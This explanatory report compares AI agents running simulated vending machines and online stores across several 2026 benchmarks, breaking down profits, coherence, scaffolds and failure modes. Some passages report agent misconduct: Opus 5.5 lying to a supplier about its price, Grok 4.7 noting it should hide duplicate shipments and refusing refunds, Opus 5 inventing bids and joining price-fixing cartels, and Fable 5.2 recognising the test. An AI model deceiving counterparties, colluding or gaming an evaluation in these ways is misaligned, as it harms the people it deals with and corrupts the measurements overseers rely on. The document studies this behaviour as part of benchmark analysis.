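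Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. GPT-5.5 held that place in late September with $7,524. If the earlier scores still stood in November, Fable 5.2 must have made at least that much, up from Fable 5.1's $5,422.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The record, set by GPT-6 Astra, is a quarter of that.

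The leading agents are also steadier than those of 2025. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a consistent rate all year. In the first Vending-Bench, even the most successful model used its tools less as time went on. Not every model is this steady, though, and Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money.

### How much of the money is coherence?

An agent's profit is the number of days it stays in business multiplied by its average profit per day. Only the number of days is a fairly direct sign of coherence. For three models that held the record at different times, the division looks roughly like this:

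| Agent | Profit | Days in business | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first test | $1,718 | 102 | $17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, version 2 | $7,518 | 365 | $21 |
| GPT-6 Astra, version 2 | $15,015 | 365 | $41 |

The last two rows are calculated as if the agents traded all year. On that assumption, Opus 4.6 made only about a fifth more per day than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did while it was selling, so its much higher profit came mainly from lasting longer. GPT-6 Astra made twice as much per day as Opus 4.6. That gain cannot come from staying in business longer, but it may come partly from better memory, for example of which supplier was cheapest.

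The comparison between the two versions is rough. Sonnet's runs ended after 2,000 messages, so it could not have traded for a year at its usual pace, however coherent it was. Version 2 has more difficult suppliers and better note-taking tools, and its score no longer includes stock. Running a 2026 model in the original test, with its 30,000-token window and message limit, would better isolate the model's contribution.

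Negotiation accounts for part of the profit per day. Andon Labs says the second trait the top models share is that they get good purchase prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Weak models overpay. For example, GPT-5.1 bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6, and it once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, said the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers", and a bigger memory would not have made it less trusting.

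Some agents also lower their costs by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competitor matched the $1.00 price. Saving 35 cents on each of 3,000 cans a year would add $1,050 to the score without making the agent any more coherent.

Misremembering is still common among models that trade successfully for a year. Andon Labs writes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it has to distinguish these errors from lies. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. Misremembering may even save the agent money, because a supplier that matches an invented price would presumably also match a misremembered one.

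Good memory can also preserve bad conduct. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that it should hide this from suppliers. It also refused most refund requests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 similarly invented supplier bids and ignored refunds while setting a record. However, GPT-6 Astra also scored well and Andon Labs never saw it lie, so a high score does not require deceit.

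The setbacks in the Claude family may partly reflect better behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier misconduct and justified it to itself. Honesty cannot explain every drop in earnings, since Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and made less than Opus 5.

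Price-fixing affects scores in Vending-Bench Arena, a separate Andon Labs competition in which several agents sell at the same location. It doesn't affect the main test, where each agent runs its machine without competitors. Opus 4.6 coordinated prices in the Arena, and bottled water rose to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

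Another complication is that Fable 5.2 recognised the test. According to 新智元, the model recalled from Backlund and Petersson's paper that each product had a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Fable 5.2 may have lost money by being too suspicious, though a model that has read about a benchmark could also use that knowledge to score higher.

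Fable 5.2's ranking is a poor guide to its ability in other long tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on a demanding coding benchmark, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 65.5%. An Anthropic engineer also had Fable 5.2 write a prototype operating system from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

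### Other shops with a shared scaffold

If newer models have become better at long tasks in general, they should also do better in other simulations. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run up to four online stores for a simulated year. Luck plays a smaller part than in Vending-Bench because a fixed program determines what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words.

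All 18 models work under the same memory rules. When the context reaches 120,000 tokens, the scaffold removes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000. The agent can keep up to 20 notes outside the context, and its instructions explain exactly when old text will disappear.

Newer models generally did better. Four successive Qwen models finished with about ¥1,000, ¥47,000, ¥165,000 and ¥416,000 on average. The last two belong to a different product line from the first two, so the models differ in more than generation. Fan and colleagues are mostly members of the Qwen team. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result overall, ¥1,431,000.

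Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both finished with an average of just under ¥260,000, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and Opus 4.7 in none. Four models accounted for all ten bankruptcies across the 90 runs. In two runs, GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had reached its bank account. It had spent too much too soon, which looks more like poor planning than forgetting.

The models also rank differently than in Vending-Bench 2. Opus 4.8 earned nearly twice as much as Opus 4.7 here but did much worse than it in Vending-Bench 2. One possible reason is that the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are language models, which an agent can talk into a bad deal. Earnings also varied with reasoning effort, with GLM 5.2 averaging ¥301,000 on "high" and only ¥115,000 on "max".

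The amount of text an agent lost does not predict how well it did. Over a year, GPT-5.5 lost about 28 context windows' worth of history and came third, while Kimi K2.6 lost three and a half and came sixteenth, with less money than it started with. Part of the reason is that agents that do more business produce more text, so they can lose more history.

### Changing the scaffold as well as the model

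*MerchantBench* tested eight models in two scaffolds, with three runs per combination, which lets readers compare the effect of a better model with that of a better scaffold. Its agents run an online store for a simulated year and can act every 12 hours.

The simpler scaffold, ReAct, gives the agent 26 tools for running the store, including a document for its notes. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, the scaffold reminds the agent to save what matters, then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. The other scaffold, Hermes, summarises old history instead of cutting it, and adds tools for writing code, planning, searching past sessions and saving procedures as reusable "skills".

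The table shows average final assets in thousands of yuan. The last two columns measure steadiness as the share of opportunities to act that the agent used in its least active 30 days.

| Model | Assets, ReAct | Assets, Hermes | Change | Least active month, ReAct | Least active month, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | +29% | 99% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | +12% | 45% | 32% |
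| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | +64% | 53% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | −4% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 | +42% | 52% | 19% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | +188% | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | +71% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 | +155% | 31% | 33% |

Hermes raised average assets by 53%. The choice of model made a larger difference, since the best model in ReAct earned six times as much as the worst. The 16 averages can be broken down as

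assets = overall average + effect of model + effect of scaffold + effect of the pairing.

The model then accounts for about 62% of the variation, the scaffold for 21%, and the pairing of model and scaffold for 17%, which includes chance. These shares depend on which models are tested. With eight models of similar strength, the scaffold's share would be larger. A good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. For example, GLM-5.2 in Hermes slightly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct.

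Hermes did not make the agents work more steadily. Averaged over the eight models, agents used 43% of their opportunities in their least active month with ReAct and 39% with Hermes. GPT-5.6 Sol became less steady with Hermes but made more money, and Qwen3.7-Max earned the most while using only 22% of its opportunities in its least active month. The extra money must have come mainly from better decisions when the agents acted. Better memory may have contributed, but so may the planning and coding tools.

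Stronger models may need the richer scaffold less. Models with more assets in ReAct tended to have smaller percentage gains from Hermes (rank correlation about −0.71). But this pattern can arise by chance, because a model with three unlucky runs in ReAct will appear to gain a lot from any change. Qwen3.7-Max's results in Hermes also varied widely from run to run, so its gain of 188% is uncertain.

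The models used the extra tools in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to price 50 candidate products at once. It also saved a procedure for running the store in each of its three Hermes runs and revised it several times. Opus 4.8 made 261 memory entries over three runs, recording theories about the business and whether it had confirmed them, but it gained only 12%. One theory was false and did lasting damage.

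### Possible causes of the improvement

Newer agents probably improved partly because they judge late deliveries better. The typical failure of 2025 began when an agent treated a late delivery as a crisis. Vending-Bench 2 made late deliveries routine, so an agent prone to this mistake would make it repeatedly. The leading agents keep trading all year, so they must usually avoid the mistake or recover from it.

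Newer models may also be better at recovering from mistakes. Reasoning models coped with planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and the first Vending-Bench tested only one reasoning model. But several reasoning models still struggled to recover from goal drift in Menon and colleagues' study.

Better use of long inputs would help explain why today's agents perform steadily with up to 69,000 tokens of context. Larger context windows seemed to hurt GPT-4o mini in the first test, but it was a small model even by 2025 standards. Andon Labs has not published a comparison of window sizes for the current leading models, which might do even better with 20,000 tokens.

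More training on long agent tasks and long contexts may explain all these changes. Backlund recalled that such training was missing at the time of the first Vending-Bench. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks should favour steady tool use and recovery from mistakes, which fits what Andon Labs sees in the top models. It could equally teach models to bargain harder or to exploit a simulation. To isolate the effect of this training, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model, one with long tasks and one without, and run both in the same scaffold.

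### What still fails

The best of the 16 combinations in *MerchantBench* earned only 27.3% as much as three people with no experience of online selling. Six did worse than a simple program that checked the store every day, removed products that did not sell and replaced them with popular ones.

Some later agents still gave up in much the same way as those of 2025. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 decided that its store could not recover, although it could still have taken useful actions. It did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. Qwen3.7-Max's activity in ReAct declined more gradually, from 68% of its opportunities to act in the first quarter of the year to 23% in the last. When it did act, it increasingly checked for problems with suppliers and spent less of its activity looking for new products.

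False beliefs also persisted in memory. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Demand for each product in the simulation is independent. Opus cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, and better recall would only have made it follow the wrong theory more consistently.

On day 282 of another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the last day of the year as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its store, with 83 days left. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. Putting the end date in every prompt would probably have prevented this.

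The agents in *E-Commerce Bench* made little use of their notes, which accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls. About a third of their 2,180 searches for products and suppliers repeated a search from earlier in the same run. Each repeat took only ten simulated minutes, so the agents may have had little reason to write down the results.

Forgetting prices and suppliers was potentially more expensive. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier, and compared the order of the prices paid with a random shuffle of those prices. Only two of the 18 models, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat the shuffle at keeping the lowest price they had already obtained. The two biggest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, did not beat it.

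Dishonest suppliers also benefited from repeat business. Agents made 1,141 deals with them, and 943 of these were for an item the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, these suppliers took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. However, the simulation does not show agents which supplier sent a faulty batch, so many agents may not have known whom to avoid.

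Fan and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the agents did not learn to buy at lower prices. The scaffold may have removed the record of the earlier price, the agents may not have saved it in their notes, or the models may be poor at learning from their own experience without further training. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Showing the agent the lowest price it had previously paid at the start of each negotiation would test the first two. If the agent still overpaid, a missing record would not be the cause.

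*RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, found related weaknesses in its agents, which gathered too little evidence before acting, decided on superficial grounds and lacked a consistent long-term policy. An agent could make the first two mistakes without any memory failure, since both can occur on the first day of the simulation.

Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent and run their own online businesses. In early December 2026, the page listed 15 businesses, including a service for printing funeral programmes and one selling Santa-themed products. All 15 were losing money, and together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The businesses may not have been open long, and an agent has very little to remember when its business has no customers.
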